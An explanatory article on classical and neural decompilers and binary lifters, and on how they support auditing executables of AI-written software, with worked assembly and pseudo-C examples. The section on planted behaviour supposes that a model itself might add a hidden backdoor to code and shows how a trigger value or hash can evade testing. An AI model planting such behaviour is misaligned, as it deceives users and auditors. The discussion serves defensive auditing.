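# Machine-learning decompilation and binary lifting for auditing AI-produced software

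## Why would anyone audit AI-produced software from its executable?

A compiler turns source code written in a high-level language such as C into an executable (or binary), a runnable file of machine instructions and data. A decompiler works in the other direction, translating the executable back into readable code that resembles C. A binary lifter translates the machine instructions into an intermediate representation (IR), a simplified language between machine code and source code that analysis tools can work on. Security analysts have used both for decades on malicious software and on commercial programs that arrive without source, and language models now do part of the work.

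AI systems write a growing share of new software, and somebody has to check it. Source code is the easiest form to check, but it is sometimes missing or comes without proof that it matches the executable, which is what runs. How well a reviewer can audit the executable without the source depends on what information the compiler discarded.

### What a compiler keeps and what it discards

Take a short C function that adds up the payments above some limit:

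```c
/* Total of all payments above the reporting limit. */
int sum_over_limit(const int *payments, int count, int limit)
{
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
        if (payments[i] > limit)
            total += payments[i];
    return total;
}
```

The listing below is one correct translation for a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor running Linux. The left column gives each instruction's position in hexadecimal, the middle column gives the machine code, and the right column gives the same instructions in assembly, a readable form of machine code.

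```
 0   31 c0          xor    eax, eax
 2   85 f6          test   esi, esi
 4   7e 18          jle    1e
 6   48 63 f6       movsxd rsi, esi
 9   48 8d 34 b7    lea    rsi, [rdi+rsi*4]
 d   8b 0f          mov    ecx, [rdi]
 f   39 d1          cmp    ecx, edx
11   7e 02          jle    15
13   01 c8          add    eax, ecx
15   48 83 c7 04    add    rdi, 4
19   48 39 f7       cmp    rdi, rsi
1c   75 ef          jne    d
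1e   c3             ret
```

The compiled code no longer contains the comment or the variable names. The running total is now in `eax`, one of the processor's registers (small storage slots), and the limit is in `edx`. The counter `i` is gone because the compiler replaced it with a memory address that advances four bytes at a time until it reaches the end of the list. The `for` loop survives only as a jump backwards at position 1c. Some information about types can still be inferred. The step of four suggests four-byte elements, and `jle` treats its operands as signed numbers, so the payments can be negative. These 31 bytes still return the same number as the source on every input for which the C language defines a result.

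Analysts usually begin by drawing a control-flow graph. Each node is a run of instructions with no jumps into or out of its middle, and each arrow is a possible next step. The listing above has six nodes and eight arrows, and the loop appears as a cycle. In an executable, a function is a stretch of code that other code enters with a call instruction and that ends by returning. Compilers can store the names and starting points of functions in the executable, along with debugging information that links instructions to source lines. Stripping removes both, so the analyst has to work out even where each function begins.

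The optimisation level, which runs from O0 to O3 in the common C compilers, also affects how closely the machine code follows the source. At O0 the compiler keeps every variable in memory and translates the source almost statement by statement. The listing above is typical of the middle levels. At O3 the compiler may process several payments with one instruction, or copy the function's body into each place that calls it, so that no separate function remains. Compiled code is also much longer than its source. In *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, one group of samples grew from an average of 12.8 source lines to 80.7 lines of assembly, and another from 71.5 to 212.3. *No More Translation at Runtime* (2026) describes a family of lifters that try to restore variables, types and symbols. This is partly guesswork, because many different source programs compile to the same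 bytes.

### Three situations a reviewer can be in

A supplier may provide source code and build instructions that let the reviewer reproduce the executable byte for byte (a reproducible build). If the compiler is trustworthy, the reviewer can then read the source and largely ignore the machine code.

A supplier may also provide source code without proof that the executable was built from it. The source may be an older version, or the build may have added something. A reviewer who reads only the source might therefore be auditing a different program from the one in use, and needs the executable to find out.

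In the remaining case there is only the executable.

One can estimate how common these cases are for AI-written software only from how the tools work. The engineering essay *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* (2026) points out that coding assistants such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude's coding tools all produce source code, which then goes through an ordinary compiler. They produce a lot of it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution*, reported that engineers at major technology companies say they have stopped writing code, and Moadel (2026), in *Elon Musk*, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. So the organisation that builds the software almost always has the source. It is less certain that anyone can rebuild the exact executable from it, because that takes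 deliberate work on the build process, and many projects probably fall into the middle case without having chosen it.

A company that sells closed-source software gives its customers executables rather than source code, whether a person or a model wrote the source. Outside reviewers therefore already commonly have only the executable to work from, whether or not AI writes machine code directly.

### Has AI begun to skip the source code?

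Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted in February 2026 that AI would write executables directly by the end of the year. NDTV quotes him as saying “you don't even bother doing coding”, since the AI “just creates the binary directly”, and he expected that binary to be more efficient than any compiler could make it. NDTV places the remark at a conference, while the *Category Error* essay places it at an xAI staff meeting. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dates one such meeting to 11 February.

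Critics object first to the cost of having a model write executables directly. A compiler needs a few hundred milliseconds of processor time for a fairly complex C program. A model would have to get every byte right and emit perhaps millions of tokens, which Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, prices at $25 per million for Claude Opus 4.6. Klaiber compares the idea with video encoding, where a model calls an existing program instead of imitating it token by token. A model good enough to beat compilers could also write a better compiler. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes something close to this, a 100,000-line compiler that the agents wrote as source code for about $20,000.

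The essay also objects that without source code, developers lose line-by-line comparison of versions, peer review, useful crash reports, and the ability to compile one program for several kinds of processor. People can read machine code with the right tools, but the effort required makes auditing it difficult. The essay therefore goes too far when it says that nobody can audit what nobody can read.

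In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), the computer scientist Nir Shavit expects that source code will stop being readable to people. He compares it to chess and Go, where programs first imitated people, then trained against themselves and played moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. The comparison is imperfect because the rules of chess determine who won, while most software has no comparable test of success, which is partly why people read the code.

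The most direct early test of models as compilers gave poor results. In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, CompilerEval, from 20 small C programs such as matrix multiplication, image rotation and audio filters. They gave four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) the source of each program's central routine and asked for assembly. They then inserted the assembly into a template, built an executable and compared its results with those from the standard compilers gcc and clang. The success rate is the share of 200 attempts at a program that built, ran and gave the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging 27.85% on Intel-type (x86) processors, 35.02% on ARM and 32.30% on RISC-V. The researchers attributed the higher rates on ARM and RISC-V to their simpler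 instructions.

Most failures were easy to notice. Of roughly 18,400 errors across the four models, 88% prevented an executable from being built, mostly because of invalid instructions, duplicate symbols, stray characters and misused registers. Another 1,156 were memory-access crashes. Only 622 came from programs that ran but produced a wrong result, the kind of error an auditor has most reason to fear. Better prompts raised the average success rate by 2.32 percentage points, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o by 5 points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that general-purpose models had no practical value as compilers at that stage, but they remained optimistic about the approach.

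Those models date from 2024, and the test gave them no chance to correct their errors. *LEGO-Compiler* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) returned error messages to the model for up to five rounds, using functions from ExeBench, a large collection of executable C code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 27.85% in CompilerEval, reached 92.4% when it translated each function whole and 99.15% when the system split the function into blocks and translated them separately. The two studies also used different programs, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. A translation counted as successful if it passed ten tests, which does not prove that it is equivalent to the original. On 40 randomly generated programs with many corner cases, the block-by-block method succeeded on 25 and direct translation on 4. In one type of failure, the model copied a number into a 16-bit variable that was too small to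 hold it.

Little had changed by January 2026. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 studies, identifies correctness and scale as the main hurdles, and describes systems that combine models with conventional compilers as the most promising route.

The newest results are much stronger, but in a narrow field. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to translate GPU kernels, the small, heavily used routines at the core of AI workloads, from the language Triton straight into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language. The translated kernels ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of the Triton compiler's output. On the one kernel used to compare models, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed, and Astra was the first model to match Triton. Model fees were generally under $1.50 for the simplest kernels, which process each number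 separately, and roughly $5 to $12 for convolution and matrix multiplication. Though high for one compilation, these fees are very small when spread over billions of runs, so the objection about cost fails for this kind of program.

Fast kernels can be hard to prove correct. Costa and colleagues tested every kernel on random inputs and could also require a proof from Volta, a tool that checks whether two kernels compute the same thing. Requiring proof from the original Volta cut matrix multiplication from 1.03 to 0.24 times Triton's speed, because the tool did not cover the instructions used in the fast versions. After the team extended Volta, it could verify ten of the twelve common kernels and six of ten from recent papers.

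Source code still exists in this arrangement, and PTX is still text, but repeated runs on the same source give different outputs. Five attempts at one convolution kernel gave speedups ranging from 1.71 to 2.23. A reviewer who has the source can therefore no longer check that it matches the executable by recompiling it and comparing the two.

A commercial product, doubleAI's Maxwell, goes further in that direction. It monitors a program as it runs and rewrites its machine code to suit the hardware and data, with no human review of the changes. The source code stays the same, so it no longer fully describes what the processor executes. *doubleAI's Maxwell rewrites code as it runs to cut compute costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim of speedups of more than 38 times on data pipelines. doubleAI's *Maxwell* page states that a formal proof accompanies every change. If so, an auditor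 would want those proofs, and a way to check them independently, more than a decompiler.

Only small demonstrations match Musk's description literally. On the website llmtobinary, a model writes a program byte by byte, with no source code or compiler, for an imaginary processor that runs in the browser. A hobby project on HN Showcase writes program images directly into a virtual machine's memory and solved 551 of 615 arithmetic tasks. Smaller models still have difficulty writing for an unfamiliar instruction set from a task description alone. *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) tested 14 openly available models, but none of the leading closed ones, and the best solved 56 of 92 tasks.

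So by early December 2026, there was some evidence for the prediction's claim about efficiency, for GPU kernels and a few other heavy workloads, but almost none for its claim about dispensing with source code.

### Honest mistakes and planted behaviour

An auditor of any of this software looks for mistakes, such as a missing length check or a loop that runs once too often, and for planted behaviour, which somebody, or possibly the model itself, added on purpose. The best-known example of planted behaviour is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that gives someone access or control the user did not agree to.

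Suppose the payments function contained one extra condition, so that it skipped any payment of exactly 4,111,307. This would add one comparison and one jump to the machine code, eight bytes in total. A random 32-bit payment has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching that value, so a test with a million random payments would reveal the condition about 0.02% of the time. Ordinary testing finds many accidental bugs because nobody chose where to hide them, but someone who plants a behaviour can choose a trigger that the tests will miss. Tools that inspect comparisons as well as outputs would find this particular number quickly. However, the author could compare a one-way hash of the payment instead, and the tool would then find the check but not the value that triggers it. Deliberate obfuscation would make the behaviour even harder to detect.

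Even after finding the condition, the reviewer has to interpret it. The number might mark a voided transaction. A comment in the source might explain this, but a dishonest author can write a false one. Costa and colleagues gave their model a similarly misleading kernel, named after one mathematical function and with comments that requested another. The model went by what the code did. A stripped executable has no such names or comments to mislead the reviewer, but it has none to help either. A planted fault can also look just like a mistake, so auditors can often show what code does but not why it is there.

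To ask these questions, reviewers need to see enough of the executable's functions, data types, control flow, and links to outside effects such as files and networks. The outside links are usually the best place to start, because code that steals data has to send it somewhere. Checking those links would not expose the altered payments function, which opens no file and contacts no server. It returns a total that is slightly too low, and to catch this a reviewer would have to notice an unexplained number in the control flow.

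## How do classical decompilers and binary lifters work, and where do they go wrong?

To notice an unexplained number in the payments function, a reviewer needs a readable version of the machine code. Classical decompilers produce one by applying rules that engineers wrote by hand. Maurice Halstead's D-Neliac showed in the 1960s that this could work, and in the 1990s Cifuentes and colleagues organised decompilation into stages modelled on a compiler's. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces many of today's classical decompilers back to that design.

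Three tools recur in the research. Ghidra is an open-source decompiler from the US National Security Agency. Hex-Rays is the decompiler in IDA Pro, a commercial program. angr, built by academic researchers, is an open-source platform for analysing executables that includes a decompiler written in Python. All three decompilers work through roughly the same stages, although a discovery at a late stage can force a tool to redo an earlier one.

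### From bytes to functions

An executable can hold constants, tables and text among its instructions, with no labels to tell them apart. On Intel-type processors an instruction takes between 1 and 15 bytes, so a disassembler (the component that turns bytes into assembly) can start at the wrong byte and still find valid instructions. The payments function begins with the bytes `31 c0 85 f6 7e 18 48 63`. A disassembler that starts at the first byte finds code that sets the total to zero, tests the count and exits if there is nothing to add up. If it starts one byte later, the other seven bytes form a single instruction, `rol byte ptr [rbp+0x48187ef6], 0x63`, which rotates the bits of a byte in memory.

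Some disassemblers read straight through the code area and risk decoding data as instructions. Others follow jumps and calls from a known starting point and can miss code that the program reaches only through an address it computes while running. Practical tools use a variety of strategies and so have different characteristics, as Pang, Yu and colleagues note in *SoK*.

In a stripped executable, the target of a call instruction is good evidence of where a function begins. Instructions that reserve memory for local variables are also good evidence, because many functions start with them, but the payments function keeps everything in registers and doesn't need them. If other code reaches it only through a stored address, a decompiler may overlook it or attach it to the preceding function.

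Decompilers also make mistakes with calls that never return. *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C* (Basque, Bajaj and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of `error` in the standard C library on Linux, which returns if its first argument is zero and otherwise ends the program. A decompiler that doesn't recognize that a call ends the program adds a false arrow to the control-flow graph, from the call to whatever code comes next.

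### Lifting and data flow

The next step is to lift the instructions into an IR. One x86 instruction often has several effects, and the IR writes each of them out. Take `cmp ecx, edx` followed by `jle 15`, the pair that skips a payment at or below the limit. In P-Code, Ghidra's IR, the pair becomes roughly this:

```
CF = ECX < EDX              (unsigned)
OF = sborrow(ECX, EDX)      (1 if the signed subtraction overflows)
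t  = ECX - EDX
SF = t < 0                  (signed)
ZF = t == 0
if ZF or (OF != SF) goto 15
```

The listing replaces Ghidra's operation names, such as `INT_SUB`, with ordinary symbols and leaves out one flag. Flags (here `CF`, `OF`, `SF` and `ZF`) are one-bit registers that record facts about the last result, such as whether it was zero.

angr lifts to VEX, an IR that comes from the debugging tool Valgrind. VEX code saves the operation and its operands, and works out a flag only where a later instruction needs it. Hex-Rays has its own IR, called microcode, and the open-source decompiler RetDec uses LLVM IR, the language inside the Clang compiler. Binary Ninja, another commercial decompiler, has IRs at several levels. Pelayo-Benedet, Borgolte and Rodríguez (2026), in *Does Representation Matter?*, illustrate such levels with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. It takes five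 instructions in assembly and shrinks to `return a > b ? a : b` in the highest-level IR. An IR also spares the developers from writing the later stages again for every type of processor.

Data-flow analysis then traces where each value comes from and where the program uses it. Nothing reads `CF` after this comparison, so the decompiler can delete that line. The remaining test of the flags is the standard way to express a signed "less than or equal", and the six lines reduce to one:

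```
if ECX <= EDX goto 15
```

### Variables, types and control flow

Compilers reuse registers, so one register may hold different variables at different times. In the payments function, `rsi` first holds the count and later the address just past the last payment. Many decompilers convert code to static single assignment form, which gives each assignment its own name and lets them split `rsi` into a number and a pointer.

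The tool finds the parameters using the calling convention, the agreed rule for passing arguments. On Linux the first three integers or pointers arrive in `rdi`, `rsi` and `rdx`. The function uses all three before it overwrites any of them, so it presumably takes three arguments. It reads from the address in `rdi`, so `rdi` holds a pointer. The four-byte steps and signed comparison noted earlier suggest that it points to an array of 32-bit signed integers, but an array of records with one such integer each would compile to the same instructions.

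Decompilers can also use a function's callers as evidence. *D-Helix* (Zou, Khan and colleagues) describes a Ghidra analysis that follows calls through the program to determine what each function takes and returns. Ghidra leaves this analysis off by default because it makes decompilation take about three times as long.

At this point the function amounts to the following, with readable names added for convenience:

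```c
    total = 0;
    if (count <= 0) goto L1e;
    end = p + count;
Ld: x = *p;
    if (x <= limit) goto L15;
    total = total + x;
L15: p = p + 1;
    if (p != end) goto Ld;
L1e: return total;
```

Structuring replaces the jumps with `if` statements and loops. A jump over a single block of code fits the pattern of an `if`, and a jump backwards with its test at the bottom fits a `do`–`while` loop. A decompiler in Ghidra's style would then print pseudo-C like this:

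```c
int FUN_00101200(int *param_1, int param_2, int param_3)
{
  int *piVar1;
  int iVar2;

  iVar2 = 0;
  if (0 < param_2) {
    piVar1 = param_1 + param_2;
    do {
      if (param_3 < *param_1) {
        iVar2 = iVar2 + *param_1;
      }
      param_1 = param_1 + 1;
    } while (param_1 != piVar1);
  }
  return iVar2;
}
```

The original `for` loop has become a `do`–`while` loop inside an `if`, because the compiler moved the loop's test to the bottom and added a separate check for an empty list. Otherwise the logic is easy to follow. The planted condition from the previous section would show up as one more comparison, with `0x3ebbcb` (4,111,307 in hexadecimal).

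Most of the names are visibly placeholders. `FUN_00101200` gives only the function's address, `param_1` only the argument's position, and `iVar2` only that the variable is an integer. Ghidra also prints `undefined4` for four bytes whose type it cannot determine, and adds a warning where it cannot follow a computed jump. These placeholders and warnings show an auditor which parts the decompiler left unresolved. However, Zou and colleagues found many inaccuracies that are not marked in this way and are hard to detect without testing.

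### Lifters that stop at the IR

Every decompiler of this kind contains a lifter, and lifters also exist as separate tools. Zou and colleagues treat the IR as the point where the lifter's work ends and the decompiler's begins. Many users need only the lifter. Chen lists automatic bug detection and the modification of existing executables among the uses of lifted code, alongside decompilation. LLVM IR is a popular target because compiler developers have already written many analysis tools for it.

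Lifters differ in how much of the program they try to reconstruct. Remill represents the processor as a data structure with a field for each register, and turns every instruction into operations on that structure. McSema uses Remill to lift whole programs. In this style, the instruction `add eax, ecx`, which adds a payment to the total, becomes something like the following, plus more lines for the flags:

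```
%a = load i32, ptr %state.rax
%c = load i32, ptr %state.rcx
%s = add i32 %a, %c
%w = zext i32 %s to i64
store i64 %w, ptr %state.rax
```

The fourth line is there because on these processors a write to `eax` also clears the upper half of the 64-bit register `rax`. A lifter that recovers variables, as RetDec does, aims for a single line:

```
%new_total = add i32 %total, %payment
```

The longer version is more likely to behave exactly like the original, since it imitates the processor and relies on very little guesswork. It is also much harder to analyse, because it keeps local variables in a block of memory that stands in for the stack, and an analysis can't easily tell which writes go to the same variable. Recovering the variables solves that problem, but the lifted program may be wrong if the lifter misjudges where one variable ends and the next begins.

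Whether an IR is good enough therefore depends on how it will be used, so Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, studied lifters through the applications that use their output. According to *BIT Empowering Binary Analysis through the LLVM Toolchain* (2026), existing lifters still often produce invalid LLVM IR or restore too little of the program's meaning, which makes later analyses unreliable or impossible.

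### Where the errors come from

Indirect jumps, whose destinations the program computes while running, have long been a problem for decompilers. Compilers often translate a `switch` statement into a table of addresses and a jump to whichever entry the value selects. The decompiler has to find the table and work out its length. If it stops too early, some cases disappear from the pseudo-C, and if it reads too far, it treats unrelated data as addresses. Yang and Nagy's *BIN2WRONG* reviewed 64 publicly reported bugs in which decompilers misrepresented a program's behaviour. It found that `switch` statements were among the hardest structures for all the decompilers, and that some errors left whole blocks of code unrecoverable.

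When a compiler inlines a function, it copies the function's code into its callers, which removes a boundary that the reader would have wanted. Compilers also replace calls to common library functions, such as the text-comparison function `strcmp`, with equivalent instructions, so a reviewer who searches for calls to `strcmp` to find a password check could miss it.

Errors in types and widths are harder to spot because the pseudo-C looks normal. Zou and colleagues trace one such error in Ghidra. The original program tested whether a character was less than 128. The lifter correctly produced the opposite test, `128 <= iVar1`. One rule rewrote this as `127 < iVar1`. Another rule saved space by narrowing the constant to a signed 8-bit number, which can hold 127. A later pass, meant to make the code more readable, reversed the condition and changed 127 back to 128, which does not fit into a signed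 8-bit number. Ghidra therefore printed `(char)iVar1 < -0x80`, which tests for a value less than −128. No signed 8-bit number is that low, so a careful reader would conclude that the code behind the test can never run. Each of the first two rules was harmless alone, and switching off either one removed the error.

In another case, Ghidra printed the 64-bit constant 1 as a 32-bit constant. The program shifted that constant left by a variable number of places and checked one bit of the result. For a shift of 48 places, the original condition is true, but the decompiled version's result is undefined in C. Yang and Nagy found that angr, Binary Ninja and the open-source decompiler Reko could all print the floating-point number 1.0 as `0x3FF0000000000000`, the integer with the same stored bits.

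Debugging information generally helps, but it can also cause errors. Ghidra showed one three-parameter function as taking no parameters. Zou and colleagues fixed this error and 25 similar ones by making Ghidra ignore the debugging information, some of which the compiler had recorded inconsistently.

Pseudo-C also fits some languages badly. C++ programs often call an object's functions through a table of addresses, and Yang and Nagy note that Microsoft's compiler and GCC lay out these tables very differently. Go programs usually store a string's length instead of marking its end with a zero byte, as C does, so a decompiler that looks for the zero byte can run several strings together. A reviewer who decompiles Go or C++ can expect more clutter and more mistakes than the payments example suggests.

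### How researchers test decompilers

Professionals have reasons to be cautious about decompiled code. In an earlier study cited by Zou and colleagues, 11 of 16 reverse engineers paid less attention to decompiled code because they considered decompilation error-prone. Zou and colleagues also surveyed 15 decompilers and found only three whose papers or product descriptions mentioned preserving the program's behaviour. Ghidra applies 151 heuristic rules, often many times to the same instruction, and its developers mostly relied on basic unit tests to check them.

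Researchers adapted methods from compiler testing to test decompilers systematically. An early tool, DecFuzzer, randomly generates C programs and alters them in ways that should not change their results on a chosen set of inputs. It compiles and decompiles each program, recompiles the decompiled code, and compares the results. The method needs source code, and DecFuzzer used only GCC with optimisation off and left out `switch` statements, text and floating-point numbers.

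D-Helix, built by Zou and colleagues, works directly on executables. It repairs the syntax of one decompiled function at a time until a compiler accepts it, then compares the recompiled function with the intermediate representation from which the decompiler started. It does this through symbolic execution, which runs each version on unknowns instead of specific numbers and produces a formula for its return value. A solver then searches for inputs on which the two formulas disagree. If there are any, D-Helix switches the decompiler's rules on and off to find the one responsible.

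Zou and colleagues ran Ghidra and angr on 2,004 executables and object files and obtained about 93,000 decompiled functions. Their tool, D-Helix, could recompile and analyse roughly 52,500 of these, and it identified 4,515 as wrong, about nine-tenths of them from angr. These errors led to the discovery of 17 previously unknown bugs. In a sample of 500 from angr, 30% of the functions had an empty body, which is an obvious failure. A subtler failure occurred when a rule that adds `return` statements for readability triggered a bug elsewhere in angr, and the pseudo-C lost the check on the result of a memory comparison.

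The true number of errors is probably higher. About 40,000 functions were never compared, mostly because they would not compile even after repairs, and there is little reason to think they had been decompiled correctly. D-Helix also concentrates on return values and treats the lifted IR as correct, so it cannot detect mistakes in disassembly or lifting. Lifters need separate tests, and *Testing Intermediate Representations for Binary Analysis* (Kim, Faerevaag and colleagues, 2017) presented the first systematic approach to testing them. A later section covers proofs that a lift is correct.

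Bin2Wrong, from Yang and Nagy, simultaneously varies the source code and how it is compiled. It can choose among six compilers, three executable formats (for Linux, Windows and macOS) and 5,183 optimisation options. The generated programs need no input, so a program and its recompiled decompilation should finish with the same variable values. Bin2Wrong runs both and compares checksums of those values.

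It found 48 bugs in seven decompilers, while DecFuzzer found none in the same experiment. Developers confirmed 30, and the other 18 were in RetDec and Relyze, whose makers did not reply. Data recovery accounted for 33 of the bugs and control flow for only five, but one of those five had the largest consequences. Binary Ninja had turned a `switch` into separate `if` statements. One case changed the variable being tested, and the new value satisfied the condition for the default case, so the decompiled version ran that case too. As a result, the developers overhauled how Binary Ninja structures control flow.

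Random testing can find only the bugs that its generated test programs trigger. FuzzFlesh, which Gorzynski and Donaldson built to concentrate on control flow, exposed bugs that two more specialised tools had missed, even though it exercised less of each decompiler overall. Neither D-Helix nor Bin2Wrong was used on Hex-Rays, the leading commercial decompiler, so their results are weak evidence of how often it is wrong.

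### Undoing the compiler's optimisations

Control-flow recovery can also produce pseudo-C that is correct but hard to read. When part of the control-flow graph fits none of a decompiler's patterns, the decompiler uses `goto` statements, which jump to another place in the function. Programmers use `goto` too (the Linux kernel contained 3,754 of them in version 6.1), so a decompiler that removes every `goto` will also remove some that were in the original source.

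Basque and colleagues wanted to know where the others come from. They took 1,150 functions from Coreutils, a collection of basic Linux commands, and traced all 3,002 `goto` statements in Hex-Rays' output to specific causes. Most were compiler optimisations, and about 17% came from ones that operate even at O0. Jump threading is a typical example:

```c
/* as written */              /* after jump threading */
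if (a && b)                   if (a && b) {
    first();                      first();
second();                         second();
if (b)                            goto L;
    third();                  }
                              second();
                              if (b) {
                          L:      third();
                              }
```

If `a` and `b` are both true, the program doesn't need to test `b` again, so the compiler copies the call to `second` into the first branch and jumps directly to `third`. A decompiler that translates the result literally prints the call twice and adds a `goto`.

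SAILR, the structuring algorithm that Basque and colleagues developed, reverses such changes. It first structures the function as well as it can, then looks near each remaining `goto` for signs of a known optimisation. For jump threading, it looks for duplicated statements, merges them and restores the condition that the compiler had skipped. Other optimisations merge statements that were separate in the source, so SAILR duplicates the merged statements. It repeats the process because compilers often apply one optimisation on top of another.

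The researchers measured the result by comparing the control-flow graph of each decompiled function with that of the source. Graph edit distance counts how many nodes and arrows one must add, remove or change to turn one graph into the other, so zero means the structures match. The table gives their results for 7,355 functions from 26 Linux packages. They had to reimplement three earlier approaches, Phoenix, DREAM and rev.ng's algorithm, inside angr.

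| | `goto` statements | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | 1,367 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 22.64 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 22.52 |
| Ghidra | 6,575 | 25.50 |
| Phoenix | 8,497 | 22.64 |
| DREAM | 0 | 45.99 |
| rev.ng | 0 | 71.29 |

DREAM and rev.ng avoid `goto` altogether by repeating conditions or code, which makes their output very different from the source. rev.ng's output contained about 167,000 function calls where the source had 54,000, so a reviewer would read many of the same calls several times. SAILR removed more than half of Hex-Rays' `goto` statements with almost no increase in edit distance.

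It did not improve the distance, and Phoenix scored the same as SAILR despite producing three times as many `goto` statements. This is partly because exact edit distances take too long to compute for large graphs, so the distance is estimated, and the estimate can be far off. In one large function the exact distance was 4 and the estimate was 306. The measure is more reliable for small functions and for telling whether a match is perfect. Basque and colleagues checked by hand only a small sample of the output for correctness.

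### Kuna, a decompiler written by a language model

A measure that a computer can calculate can also serve as a target for a language model. In July 2026 Zion Basque, who led the work on SAILR, released Kuna, a decompiler written almost entirely by a language model. It began as a translation of Ghidra into Rust, with a pipeline reworked to resemble angr's. Basque explains in the release announcement, *Kuna* (Basque, 2026), that the model studied functions on which Kuna did worse than other decompilers, particularly IDA Pro, and changed Kuna's code to close the gap. The model reimplemented more than 20 features of angr that had taken researchers years to design.

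On C programs, Kuna structured 44.4% of functions perfectly, compared with 45.7% for IDA Pro 9.2. That is a strong result for a summer's work, although Basque stresses that it depended on decades of earlier research, open-source code and people to choose the metrics. The post does not define "perfectly", but in the SAILR study's terms it would mean an edit distance of zero from the source. Each decompiler fell short of perfect structure on more than half of the functions.

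The percentage measures very little besides the shape of the control flow. If a decompiler printed `*param_1 < param_3` in the payments function instead of `param_3 < *param_1`, the function would appear to add up the payments below the limit, but its control-flow graph would have the same nodes and arrows and would still count as perfect. Ghidra's mistaken −128 would go undetected for the same reason. Basque lists types, variable identification, reversing optimisations and recompilability as areas where Kuna still needs work.

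The project's code repository, *Kuna*, says that language models increasingly read decompiled code while people read the models' reports. Kuna therefore puts the quality of the text ahead of graphical features, and a model can switch individual transformations on or off to suit its task. People are meant to audit the main ideas through a plain-English specification, since Basque considers the code hard to extend by hand. Every change must pass four sets of tests, one of which contains 675 checks inherited from Ghidra. Those checks guard against losing what Ghidra already did correctly, but they cannot be expected to catch errors that Ghidra's developers never thought to test for.

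## How do neural decompilers work, and what do they add?

A language model wrote most of Kuna, but Kuna still decompiles by applying rules. In a neural decompiler, the model itself does the decompiling. It predicts source code from assembly or from a classical decompiler's pseudo-C. For the payments function, a good one might print something like this:

```c
int sum_above_threshold(int *values, int n, int threshold)
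{
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (values[i] > threshold)
            sum += values[i];
    return sum;
}
```

The behaviour is right, and the code is much easier to read than `FUN_00101200`. However, "threshold" and the other names are guesses based on similar code. The model could also have output `>=` instead of `>`, and the code would have looked just as convincing.

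### Predicting source code one token at a time

Abusabha and Hwang date modern neural decompilation to 2018, when Katz and colleagues treated the task as translation and used a recurrent neural network to turn short pieces of assembly into C. Most current systems use large language models, but the task has the same form. Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, write it as a conditional distribution, which gives every possible source text S a probability given an input x. The input is assembly or pseudo-C, and the model builds up S one token (a word, symbol or fragment of a word) at a time:

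```
P(S | x) = P(s1 | x) * P(s2 | x, s1) * P(s3 | x, s1, s2) * ...
```

A probability distribution suits decompilation because many different source programs can compile to the same executable. *A Neural-based Program Decompiler* (2019) counts as correct any program that compiles to the same low-level code as the original. By that definition, the payments function would be equally correct with `payments` renamed to `temperatures`.

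To make training examples, researchers compile open-source functions and pair each source with its assembly or pseudo-C. Training then minimises this loss:

```
loss = - log P(s1 | x) - log P(s2 | x, s1) - log P(s3 | x, s1, s2) - ...
```

The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to the exact token the programmer wrote, and it does not measure the code's behaviour. Suppose a model gives the correct `>` in the payments function a probability of 0.6 and the incorrect `>=` a probability of 0.4. The loss for that token is about 0.5. If the model gives the name `payments` a probability of 0.01, which is reasonable when the executable holds no trace of it, the loss is about 4.6. An unguessable name therefore adds about nine times as much to the loss as serious doubt about a comparison that affects the total. *SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about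 a misplaced semicolon, which stops the code from compiling but may add no more to the loss than a different variable name.

A model trained this way also learns what code usually looks like. That helps it choose names, but it can harm an audit, because planted code is unusual and the model may replace it with something more common. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) gives an example of this in a harmless function. The function searches for two factors of a number and stops only when they multiply back to that number. LLM4Decompile, a widely used family of neural decompilers, produced a tidy version without that check. Given 10, the original returns 5 and 2, while the neural version returns 3 and 3.

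### Models that read assembly

End-to-end models take assembly as input and output source code. SLaDe, an early example, treats decompilation as translation and works on one function at a time. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) notes that SLaDe needs a separate model for each type of processor. SLaDe also uses a type-inference program to supply missing types and tests to help choose among several outputs. Nova, a later model, adds a form of attention designed for assembly. LLM4Decompile also has an end-to-end version.

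Researchers have also tried lifting with neural networks instead of handwritten rules. Forklift, from 2024, and Meta's LLM Compiler, which was trained on 546 billion tokens of LLVM IR and assembly, can both translate assembly into LLVM IR. One version of LLM Compiler scored 0.95 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, but the evaluation did not establish whether the output would run. A lifted program with one wrong comparison could still score close to 1.

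### Models that rewrite pseudo-C

Refinement models start from a classical decompiler's output. LLM4Decompile-Ref, for example, rewrites Ghidra's pseudo-C. Shypula and colleagues give two reasons for this choice: pseudo-C is much shorter than assembly, and decades of engineering have already gone into getting its behaviour right.

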